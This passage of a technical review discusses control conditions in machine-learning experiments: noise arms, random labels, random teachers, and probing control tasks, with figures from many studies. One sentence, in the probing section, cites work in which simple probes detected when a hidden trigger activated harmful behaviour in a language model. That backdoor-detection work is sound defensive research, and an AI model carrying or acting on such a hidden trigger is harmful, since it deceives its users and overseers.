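| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without |
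|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Sender without | 54.6 | 52.8 |

The added layers might have helped simply by making the networks more complex. To test this, Farrell and colleagues trained networks with and without the schema on one image classification task, then retrained the last block on another. Both kinds of network did equally well, so the researchers concluded that the schema helps specifically with judging attention.

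A second task of this kind tests whether the added layers help with everything. If they help with only some tasks, the cause could still be their structure rather than what they learned to predict. For example, these layers can switch off attention scores, which makes the attention of a sender with a schema sparser. Sparse patterns may be easier to tell from scrambled ones even if the sender never learned to predict its attention. The added layers also stay on the main path, so the comparison needs one arm with the same layers and no prediction loss, and another that predicts random or shuffled attention scores.

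The sender has the largest effect in the experiment, but the second task does not test it. Retraining on new images tests how well a network learns a new classification, which is relevant to the receiver, but not whether some other addition to the network would make a sender's attention easier to recognise.

The comparison for the receiver is also imprecise. The reported statistical power was 0.11, meaning that the test had an 11 per cent chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one observed. This figure follows directly from the p-value of 0.46, so it adds little to it. A more useful figure is the test's chance of detecting an effect as large as the receiver's in the main experiment, which was about 0.6 standard deviations. That chance was roughly 60 per cent, based on the 27 or so results for each type of network that the published statistics imply. The comparison of ordinary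 classification accuracy, with a reported power of 0.06, has the same weakness.

In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured an image together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without one. Here too, the networks with a schema had extra layers, and no condition separated the effect of those layers from the effect of the target.

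Training classifiers to predict their own internal activations may have helped by making the networks simpler. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) added extra outputs for this second task and removed them before measuring the networks. On MNIST, the networks trained this way had less widely spread weights in the final layer and scored lower on a more theoretical measure of complexity. The reduction was generally larger when the second task counted for more in training, but classification did not become more accurate. Two of the smaller networks failed to learn the digits when the second task counted for much more.

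A network trained to predict its own activations can change its target, which it can't do with a label. Training can reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations either by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict. Random targets would be a poor control because they are fixed. A better control would be to predict the activations of a separate, frozen network, which are just as complicated but cannot become simpler. If only the adjustable target reduced complexity, the network would be simplifying itself to make the prediction easier, as Farrell and colleagues suspect for their senders.

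### Brain recordings as targets

Brain recordings are expensive targets, so it matters whether a cheaper target would work as well. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three speech models on 6.4 hours of stories per participant. An added head predicted the listener's brain activity, which a scanner recorded about every two seconds. The resulting models were better at predicting new recordings from language areas of the brain, relied less on low-level features of the sound, and did better on tasks that involve the meaning of speech.

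In the noise arm, the same head predicted recordings that the researchers had rearranged in blocks, which breaks the link to the story but keeps the resemblance between neighbouring recordings. The true recordings gave better results than the rearranged ones, so extra training on brain-like signals does not explain the gains. However, training stopped when the loss on held-out stories levelled off or began to rise, and with rearranged recordings that could happen very early. The noise arm might then have changed less because it trained for less time.

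Other arms tested whether the information had to come from a brain. Further training on the audio alone left performance about the same. Training on the internal activations of text models instead of brain recordings improved performance on two tasks, the same two that gained most from the recordings. *BrainWavLM* (2025) made a similar comparison of how well a speech model predicts brain responses. Training on brain recordings improved prediction by 12.5 per cent, and training on activations from the language model LLaMA improved it by 11.1 per cent. Most of the benefit is therefore available without brain recordings, even on a measure that should favour them. A noise arm alone would not have shown this, because it tests only whether the target is informative.

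In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to keep predicting text while getting worse at predicting the brain activity of people who had read the same text. A head learned to predict the brain recordings, but training reversed its gradient before passing it to the model, so the model lost features that the head could use. The noise arm used the same head and reversed gradient but shuffled the order of the recordings. On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost their match to the brain generally did worse than those in the noise arm. The difference was significant for models based on BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other, where training had removed less of the match.

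Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match to the brain is necessary for language ability. Their noise arm controls for the additional text, the head and the reversal procedure, but it removes less information from the model. Because the recordings in that arm are shuffled, the head cannot learn to predict new ones, and the reversed gradient has little useful information to erase. With the true order, the head can use anything in the text that affects the brain, including grammar and meaning. Erasing those features would harm language ability even if their connection to the brain were incidental. A stricter control would reverse the gradient from another target that is as predictable from the text as the recordings are.

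Merlin and Toneva also compared only pairs of models in which the match to the brain had dropped significantly and the ability to predict text had not. For BERT and one set of recordings, this left six of the eight participants. The selection makes sense as a check that the procedure worked, but it may favour pairs in which the procedure did more damage overall. Some further support comes from models they trained to predict the brain better. These models improved on the originals, especially in tests of grammar and meaning, and harm from noise cannot explain those gains.

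Testing whether a finished system uses brain data does not require training on noise. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a system that turns brain recordings into sentences. One control feeds the system random noise, which lacks the structure of real recordings. Another shuffles the features computed from real recordings just before the system assembles the sentence. The shuffled features are still realistic but no longer match the words, and the shuffle cannot change the network because training is already over.

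### Why noise mattered in some experiments and not in others

Much of the difference between the malware and photograph experiments comes from where the random target acts. The malware detector had a separate head for the random bits. Without memorising them, that head could reach its best loss by ignoring its input and always predicting 0.5, after which it no longer disturbed the shared layers. HINT, SCR and VisFIS have no such head, and their losses depend on how the main network reaches its answer. The network can therefore reduce these losses only by changing the parameters that produce the answer. As a result, random importance scores had large effects, which were good or bad depending on the objective and the test. They helped on VQA-CPv2, where it is an advantage to forget the training frequencies, and did harm on VQAv2, where those frequencies are still useful.

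When the auxiliary target has its own head, that head's accuracy on the random training targets shows whether the network fitted the noise or learned to ignore it. For losses without a head, the equivalent check is the drop in accuracy on the main training data. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting that drop alongside test accuracy, since a network that had learned to look at the right part of a photograph should not get much worse at the questions it trained on.

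## Does training on noise change a network in ways that distort the control?

Training on noise can make a network better or worse at its main task. Random importance scores improved accuracy in visual question answering, for example, and random rewards can improve language models. Comparison with the noise arm therefore understates the gain from adding the true targets when noise helps, and overstates it when noise does harm, as in the invented example with four arms.

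An arm without an extra target shows which of these has happened, but not why. The cause matters because some effects of training on noise would occur with any target. Subtracting the noise arm cancels these shared effects and leaves the contribution of the information in the true targets, but it introduces an error if an effect occurs only with noise.

### Early layers align with the inputs

In 2018, *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* showed that memorising random labels can prepare a network for a real task, in this case recognising actions in video clips. Pre-training on random labels for clips from another dataset raised accuracy from 32.9 to 34.6 per cent on one set of clips, from 17.4 to 18.2 on a second and from 35.0 to 40.2 on a third, much larger one. On the largest set, pre-training with correct labels raised accuracy to 69.8 per cent, a gain of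 34.8 points compared with 5.2 for random labels, but the random-label network used only about 40 per cent of the pre-training clips.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) investigated why training on random labels can help a network learn a later task faster. They first ruled out weight growth as the explanation. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which changes the effective learning rate afterwards, so they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage of training. Networks that had memorised random labels still usually learned the next task faster.

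Their explanation starts with the first layer. The principal components of a set of inputs are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary without being correlated. The weights of each first-layer unit also form a direction in the same space. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels gives the weights the same principal components as the inputs. The proof assumes inputs from a normal distribution centred on zero, and it rests on symmetry:

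1. Reverse the sign of every input along one principal component. The distribution of the inputs stays the same.
2. Random labels do not depend on the inputs, so the joint distribution of inputs and labels also stays the same.
3. The random starting weights favour no direction, so reversing them along that component leaves their distribution unchanged too.
4. A unit uses its input x only through the weighted sum w·x. Reversing both w and x along the component leaves this sum unchanged, so training proceeds exactly as before, but with mirrored weights.
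5. The trained weights must therefore have the same distribution as their mirror image. If w₁ and w₂ are a unit's weights along two different components, the average of w₁w₂ equals the average of −w₁w₂, so it is zero.

Weights along different components are therefore uncorrelated, so the weights and the inputs share their principal components. With true labels, step 2 fails because the mirrored input might belong to another class. But Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in convolutional networks trained on true labels. They suggest this is because the small image patches that reach a first-layer filter reveal almost nothing about the image's class.

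The proof does not determine how large the weights become along each component. In the experiments, components with more input variance had larger weights up to a point, beyond which the weights got smaller as variance increased. The researchers' informal explanation is that directions with more variance get larger gradients, but training limits the weights along the directions with the most variance because these would otherwise drown out the rest of the input.

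To test whether alignment speeds up learning, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained filters of a small network with random ones that had the same variances and correlations. This reproduced nearly all of the gain. They also computed such starting weights from the images alone, without training on noise. With three layers set this way, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40 per cent after 100 training steps and 56 per cent after 1,000, compared with 31 and 53 per cent from ordinary starting weights.

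Alignment therefore helps the noise arm most in short runs. The comparison with noise then understates the total benefit of pre-training on true targets, although those targets should also align the early layers. An extra arm that starts from weights computed from the inputs would reveal the effect. If it does as well as the noise arm, alignment is enough to explain the benefit of noise. When a network trains on the main task and the noise together, the main task already aligns the early layers, so noise should help less.

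### Noise can help one task and hurt another

Recent experiments with networks that represent a single image show how much the effect of noise depends on the task. One such network predicts a pixel's brightness from its coordinates. It normally learns coarse shapes quickly and fine detail slowly. In *Target noise*, Wang and Alkhalifah (2026) first trained it to reproduce pure noise for 200 steps. After 50 further steps on a real image, it showed more detail than a network with ordinary starting weights, and it stayed ahead for the rest of training.

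The researchers attribute this to how a training step at one pixel changes the predictions at others. In the ordinary network, the change spreads widely, which favours smooth patterns. After training on noise, the change mainly affects nearby pixels. In the standard approximation, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ depends on the pattern. If λ is 1 for a coarse pattern and 0.01 for a fine one, the fine error falls by only 1 per cent in the time the coarse error takes to fall by 63 per cent. Training on noise made the values of λ more equal.

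That is a disadvantage when the fine detail is unwanted. In another experiment, Wang and Alkhalifah trained two networks on a noisy photograph, one of which had first trained on noise, and compared their outputs with the clean original. The network that had first trained on noise reached its best result sooner, but after about 1,500 steps it began to reproduce the photograph's noise and got worse, while the ordinary network was still improving. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) reports the same trade-off. Unstructured noise greatly improved how well networks could fit new images but made them poor at removing noise. Noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural images worked well for both.

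A noise arm can therefore make true targets look less valuable on one test and more valuable on another, and the bias on a single test may reverse during training. Researchers can check whether the result depends on how the noise was drawn by adding an arm with more natural noise, and whether it depends on when training stopped by comparing scores from throughout training.

### Later layers can lose useful units

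Maennel and colleagues also found cases where random labels slowed later learning. They trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images. In some settings, the network learned the second set faster than an untrained one, but it learned more slowly when they changed the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes. Its final test accuracy on true labels was lower in both cases.

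In the slow case, many units in the later layers stopped responding to nearly all images as soon as the second stage began. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. This leaves the network with fewer working units for the new task. Widening the layers reduced the harm because enough units remained active.

In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST digits with random labels and compared that layer with an untrained one. To compare two layers, they found each image's nearest neighbour in one layer's representation and checked how near it was in the other's. The layer that better predicts the other's neighbours is the more informative one.

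When the training set was large and the networks had about 20 or 30 times as many parameters as training images, the untrained layer was more informative than the one trained on random labels. A classifier that learned the true digits was also more accurate when it used the untrained features. These results are compatible with faster learning after random labels, because weights can be a good starting point for training without providing good features themselves. Umar and colleagues tested the features as they were, whereas Maennel and colleagues let the network continue to change them.

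If the noise-trained layers stay on the main path, this damage makes the comparison overstate the value of true targets. Two extra arms can reveal it, one with the same layers left untrained and one with wider layers. Counting the units that never respond to any image is a quicker first check.

The risk is probably lower for a head that engineers discard. Umar and colleagues found that when only some labels were random, the hidden layers of very large networks were almost as informative as those of networks trained on clean labels. Most of the information disappeared between the last hidden layer and the output.

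### Augmentation lets a network learn from random labels

Maennel and colleagues did not use data augmentation, which can reverse their result. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random labels while augmenting the images by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blending them. Every augmented copy kept the original image's random label.

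Each network had a large encoder followed by a projector, a small network with one hidden layer. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and used its features to find the 20 training images most similar to each test image. They then predicted the test image's class from the true labels of those 20 images. This measures whether images of the same true class have similar features, even though the encoder never trained on the true classes. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet18 encoder on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and the differences in percentage points.

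| Training images | Untrained | Random labels | True labels | True minus untrained | True minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 40.6 | 12.4 | 83.6 | 43.0 | 71.2 |
| augmented | 40.6 | 76.2 | 91.3 | 50.7 | 15.1 |

Without augmentation, training on random labels destroyed most of the useful structure that even an untrained encoder has, so a comparison with the noise arm would overstate the benefit of training on true labels by 28 points. With augmentation, training on random labels nearly doubled the untrained encoder's accuracy, so the comparison would understate the benefit by 36 points.

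Anagnostidis and colleagues repeated the measurement at each layer, using both the true and the random labels. Throughout the encoder, the features helped predict the true classes but predicted the random labels no better than chance. In the projector, this pattern reversed. The network had memorised the random labels in its last few layers, while the earlier layers had learned general features. Without augmentation, accuracy also fell more at deeper layers. It dropped from 36.9 to 34.3 per cent at the earliest layer measured and from 40.2 to 12.4 per cent at the end of the encoder.

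The researchers think this happens because augmentation produces more images than the network can memorise one by one. When they made enough altered copies and gave each its own random label, the network could no longer fit them all in the available training time. But if all the copies of an image share a label, the network can give them similar features and memorise one label for the group. Features that stay the same when an image is cropped or recoloured tend to be useful for recognising objects.

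They checked this by dividing the average distance between the features of two copies of the same image by the average distance between the features of different images. The ratio was 0.87 in an untrained network, 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation, and 0.68 after training on random labels with augmentation.

Another test replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 images with about 50 different photographs of the same true class, all given that image's random label. Accuracy was 12.4 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, of 1,000 images. The network could memorise all 50,000 photographs separately, so it did not have to find anything that those with the same label had in common.

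Neither the training loss nor the accuracy improved for about 3,000 passes through the data, and then both improved rapidly. Becker and colleagues trained their main networks for only 90 and 200 passes, so a noise arm of ordinary length may end before the network learns anything from augmentation. The benefit of augmentation should also be smaller in a network that trains on a main task at the same time, since true labels and augmentation already teach it to ignore cropping and recolouring.

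Researchers can test for this mechanism by adding an arm that draws a new random label for every altered copy of an image. The new arm keeps the same images, augmentation and noise, but copies of the same image no longer share a label. If the noise arm's advantage disappears in the new arm, the network had been learning from the shared labels.

### A second output can regularise the first

Caruana suggested in 1997 that an unrelated second task might reduce overfitting. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, proved that an extra output can change the function a network learns for its main task, even if the output's targets are random. They studied networks with one hidden layer that fit their training points exactly with the smallest possible weights, as weight decay encourages.

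With a single input number, such a network's output is a line made of straight segments. Each hidden unit adds one bend, and weight decay penalises the bend by the size of its change in slope. Suppose the line must reach the training point (0, 0) with a slope of −1 and leave the training point (1, 0) with a slope of 1. It can run flat between the points, changing slope by 1 at each, for a total penalty of 2. It can also continue down to (0.5, −0.5) and change slope by 2 there. The penalty is the same, so weight decay does not favour either line.

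Now we add a random second output whose slope must change by +1 at the first point and by −1 at the second. The two outputs share the hidden units, and each unit's penalty is the length of the vector formed by its two slope changes. If the main output runs flat, the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), for a total penalty of 2√2, or about 2.83. If it turns halfway, the network needs three units, with vectors (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, −1), for a total penalty of 4. The flat line now has the lower penalty because both outputs can use the same bends.

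Nakhleh and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points by straight lines is always one of the lowest-penalty solutions, and that with two or more outputs it is almost always the only one. In their experiments, three networks with different starting weights learned three different functions through the same five points. When the networks also had to fit five random numbers, all three learned the straight-line solution. With two inputs and 100 random yes-or-no outputs, the functions learned for the main task were also nearly identical, and often much smoother than without the extra outputs. *Multitask Learning for Neural Network Regularization* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2024) reports that more random outputs gave smoother functions on average, and that the variance of the random labels also mattered.

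The theorem implies that, with a single input, true and random extra targets almost always lead to the same main function. The comparison with noise then gives a difference of zero, even if adding either target improves predictions on new data. Zero is the correct measure of what the information in the true targets contributes, but it understates their practical benefit. If the real function turns sharply between the training points, both kinds of target could make the main prediction worse, and the difference would still be zero.

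The arm without a second target reveals this effect. Stronger weight decay is no substitute in the example, because both lines incur the same weight penalty at any decay strength. Varying the number and scale of the random outputs also helps, since a regularising effect should change with them. The theory covers only shallow networks, and it is unknown whether ordinary training always finds the solution with the smallest penalty.

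Recent results suggest that whether noisy training data helps depends on the size of the network and the amount of noise. Umar and colleagues found that training with some random labels reduced test error on MNIST when the network was too small to fit its training set, but sharply increased it when the network was just large enough. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that random noise in GPT-2's training data had little effect on the loss, and that a small amount sometimes improved generalisation. Both studies put the noise in the main training data, so they are only indirect evidence about a separate noise target.

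### Competition for shared layers

Noise can also take up shared features that the main task needs. If training with a noise head has converged, the total gradient at the shared layers is zero, so

∂L_main/∂θ = −λ · ∂L_noise/∂θ.

If the right-hand side is not zero, the main loss could still fall, but the noise loss would rise enough to outweigh the gain. The two tasks stop competing if the noise head ignores its input, as in the malware detector, or if the network fits the noise perfectly. Competition should therefore be strongest when the network has memorised some of the noise and is still fitting the rest.

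Competition for capacity in the shared layers raises the main loss on the training data. On new data, the result may be worse because useful features are missing, or better because the network overfits less. The comparison with noise overstates the value of true targets in the first case and understates it in the second. Repeating the noise arm and the no-target arm with wider shared layers would help show whether competition causes the difference between them. If it does, the difference should shrink.

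The random-label head of Becker and colleagues could help distinguish the two cases, because it measures memorisation without affecting the shared layers. They found that the head's accuracy fell under dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels), which are all standard regularisers. A noise target that reduces overfitting might also lower this accuracy, whereas one that fills the shared layers with details of individual examples should raise it. The head would need different random labels from those in the noise arm.

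### Random functions of the input

Competition need not be harmful if the random target depends on the input. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained a student network to copy the outputs of a teacher network whose weights were random and fixed. This training used no labels or data augmentation. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features.

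On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 35.5 per cent accurate with the features of a random ResNet18 teacher and 46.0 per cent accurate with those of its student. For VGG11, accuracy was 36.6 per cent with the teacher's features and 52.0 per cent with the student's. The classifier was 39.0 per cent accurate with raw pixels, so the students had done more than preserve information that the random teachers lost.

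The students in these experiments started with almost the same weights as their teachers. When students started from independent weights instead, they improved less, but still considerably. The features became much worse when the networks trained on random noise instead of images, so the students must have learned something from the structure of the images. Sarnthein and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training process, since the teacher contains no information about the classes.

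The reason random targets help is clearer in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) gave agents an extra head that predicted random features of what they would see after random sequences of actions. The future values of these features still depended on how the game worked.

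In a simple example from the paper, an agent in an empty seven-by-seven room predicts whether its moves will hit a wall. One-step predictions distinguish only the corners, the edges and the interior. Three-step predictions identify every cell, because the middle of a row is the only place from which three moves left or right never hit a wall. The network must therefore represent the agent's position to predict well. Features trained only on three-step wall predictions were good enough to estimate future rewards without error. Four-step predictions about 64 random features did as well as those about walls.

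Zheng and colleagues then tested random predictions on 49 Atari games and 12 three-dimensional tasks. The random predictions matched or outperformed hand-designed extra targets. The researchers also blocked the reward gradient before it reached the shared layers, so that only the random predictions trained those layers. These agents still outperformed ordinary agents whose layers all trained on rewards on Atari, and they equalled the ordinary agents' final performance on the other tasks.

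*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) analyses a related method, in which each extra head predicts the total future reward under a randomly generated reward function r. If P gives the probabilities of moving between states and γ is the discount on later rewards, the target is

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Even if r is pure noise, the terms with P contain information about which states follow which, so states close together in time get similar values. Suppose state A always leads to B and B to C, and r is 1 at C and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, provided the agent never returns to C.

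When real rewards are rare, an agent can learn to predict near-zero reward by shrinking its output weights towards zero, and the shared layers then stop receiving a useful gradient. Training on random reward functions prevents this. The paper proves that, in a simplified model with infinitely many heads, this training produces features that reflect how states follow one another. In experiments, it worked well in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, but was unstable in *Seaquest*. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) notes that random targets make the shared layers represent information largely unrelated to the main task, but that this can still help when rewards are rare.

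If predicting a random function of the input teaches the noise arm useful features, its score rises and the comparison understates the benefit of the true targets. Training another arm on the same random values, shuffled among the examples, isolates this effect. Any advantage of the unshuffled arm over the shuffled one arises because its targets depend on the input.

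## Is a probe reading the network or learning the task itself?

Researchers use probes to find out what information a trained network's activations contain. A probe consists of one or more new layers that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from those activations while the network stays frozen. If the probe is accurate, the network may have learned to represent the property. But the probe has its own trainable parameters and is trained on labelled examples, so it may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe with enough capacity and data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

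Training the same probe on random labels helps to show whether it is reading the network or learning the task itself. The network is frozen, so the random labels cannot change it, whereas random targets can change a network that is trained on them.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. In their first task, the probe assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control, they randomly chose a tag for each distinct word, with common tags more likely, and used it wherever that word appeared. For example, if they chose the past-tense verb tag for "dog", then "dog" had that tag in every sentence.

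Because each word keeps its tag, researchers can test the control on new sentences. A probe does well if it can identify the word from the activations and has memorised the word's tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, whatever its capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses this weaker kind of control. Across 13 language models, its probes were 69 to 91 per cent accurate on a three-class task, and about 33 per cent with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result makes leaks from the test data unlikely, but it does not show how much the probes could memorise. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) notes that some controls score at chance by construction and so only verify the set-up.

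In Hewitt and Liang's second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. The control randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo. Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies shown because of rounding.

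| Probe | Tagging, real | Tagging, control | Selectivity | Dependencies, real | Dependencies, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 on random tags. The larger probe could memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so it might have reached most of its 97.3 per cent on real tags by memorising each word's usual tag. The linear probe could memorise far fewer but was about as accurate on real tags, so its accuracy is better evidence that the activations themselves distinguish parts of speech. The control measures how much a probe can memorise when there is no other way to succeed. The linear probe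 may memorise much less on the real task, so the control does not show that 26 points of its accuracy come from the network and the rest from memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang also restricted both tagging probes to ten intermediate units. The linear probe then scored 97.0 per cent on real tags and 64.0 on random ones, and the probe with a hidden layer scored 97.2 and 80.6. The two probes have weight matrices of the same size and differ essentially only in the ReLUs, which raised accuracy by 16.6 points on random tags but only 0.2 on real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, left the selectivity of the full-sized probe with one hidden layer almost unchanged, at 4.1. It raised the selectivity of the bilinear dependency probe from 6.6 to 16.7.

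The dependency results are harder to interpret because the larger probes were also 3 to 5 points more accurate on the real task. The extra accuracy could come from information in the network that the bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their activations, cannot extract, or from the larger probes learning more of the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang accept that a less selective probe can be the right choice here.

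### Is memorising words a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a network and learning the task. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations R contain about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new data cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property. A lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however large it is.

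Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, even a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network if every sentence produces different activations. The activations would then contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, so the probe would measure how well the sentence determines the property. They concede that researchers may really want to know how easy the information is to extract, which the amount of information does not show.

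Their own experiments show how hard it is to keep ease of extraction from affecting the estimates. They compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which represents a word the same way in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's tag as the word alone does. Yet the estimated information was lower for BERT than for fastText in six of 11 languages, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Even large, well-tuned probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's activations.

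Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. It gives each word only one tag, whereas a real word can have several, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no learned parameters can therefore solve the task by returning the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for any new word. If 5 per cent of test words are new and the most common tag is right for a tenth of them, the table scores 95.5 per cent. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising words, since that is part of knowing a language.

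The control is a lookup task because it is meant to detect probes that act as lookup tables. Real tagging is also close to a lookup task. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the fastText representation of a word removed 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about its tag, and BERT removed 3.38. A probe that can memorise words can therefore tag well with little other information.

The control is less suitable for properties that depend mostly on context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured selectivity throughout the training of two language models. Selectivity was always negative for two grammatical properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence structure. This was because a word's identity was easier to read than either property. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the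 negative values don't mean that the models had learned nothing. For some other tasks, the control score was so poor that selectivity exceeded the real score. Selectivity values are therefore not comparable across tasks.

Whether memorisation matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe simple probes that detected when a hidden trigger had activated harmful behaviour in a language model. Such a detector only has to work on new inputs, so it makes no difference whether the network or the probe did most of the computation. The distinction matters when researchers want to claim that the network learned the property.

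Testing the probe only on words absent from its training data also rules out memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes that count characters, and argues that it makes a control task unnecessary. But the probe could still have learned to work out the count from other information in the activations, such as traces of the word's spelling.

### Control accuracy also depends on the network

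Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more serious problem. They used the same kind of control on GPT-2, both as trained and with all its parameters reset to random values. They tested two ordinary probes and prompting, which trains a list of vectors placed before the text and has the frozen GPT-2 produce the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trained network, real tags | Trained network, random tags | Selectivity | Random network, real tags | Random network, random tags |
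|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy was between 13 and 67 points lower for the random network than for the trained one, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. To give a word its random tag, the probe must first identify the word from the activations, and this was evidently easier in the trained network.

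Hewitt and Liang's results show the same dependence. Their linear probe was 71.2 per cent accurate on random tags with ELMo's first layer, 65.2 per cent with the second and 75.7 per cent with an untrained network. The untrained network made memorisation easier here but harder in GPT-2, probably because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received ELMo's trained word representations as input, while Li and colleagues had reset everything.

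Selectivity therefore describes a probe and a set of activations together. We can still use it to compare probes on the same activations, which is how Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe's hidden layers mainly add the ability to memorise. Using it to compare a network's layers, or different networks, is riskier. ELMo's second layer had a selectivity 5.4 points higher than the first, although its accuracy on the real task was 0.6 points lower. The whole advantage in selectivity came from words being harder to identify in the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude only that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may be due to word identity and not to a better representation of parts of speech.

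The two controls also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the worst selectivity of the three methods. But on the random network, where a good probe should fail, it did barely better than always choosing the most common tag, which would score 12.6 per cent on real tags and 6.6 per cent on random ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting learns little by itself.

However, prompting learned 74.5 per cent of the random tags with the trained network. GPT-2 could not have encoded those tags in advance, so the trained vectors must have stored them. Prompting can therefore memorise a great deal, but apparently only with a trained network. The control task revealed this ability when the random-network test did not, which is a good argument for keeping selectivity.

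Training GPT-2 raised the multilayer probe's accuracy by 46 points on real tags and by 24 on random ones, so about half of the gain on real tags might come from words being easier to identify. The remaining 22 points are better evidence that GPT-2 learned something about parts of speech. The subtraction is only rough, since an accuracy of 94 per cent leaves little room for further improvement.

### Random labels or random weights?

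Randomising the labels tests whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising, and randomising the network's weights tests whether it could have succeeded on inputs passed through an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares trained networks with 100 randomised copies. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The other layers also contain information about the tags, but much of it was already in the representations of individual words and survives passing through random layers.

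The outcome depends on which weights are randomised. In another experiment, researchers kept a small language model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45 per cent of the variance using the word representations alone and about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The probe did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones. This comparison measures what the trained layers add to the word representations, so researchers would have to randomise those representations too to measure the effect of all the training.

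A network with random weights sometimes does better than the trained one. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, a pretrained network scored 0.570 at distinguishing normal brain recordings from those of people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, where 0.5 is chance, and the same network with random weights scored 0.667. Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

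| Control | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
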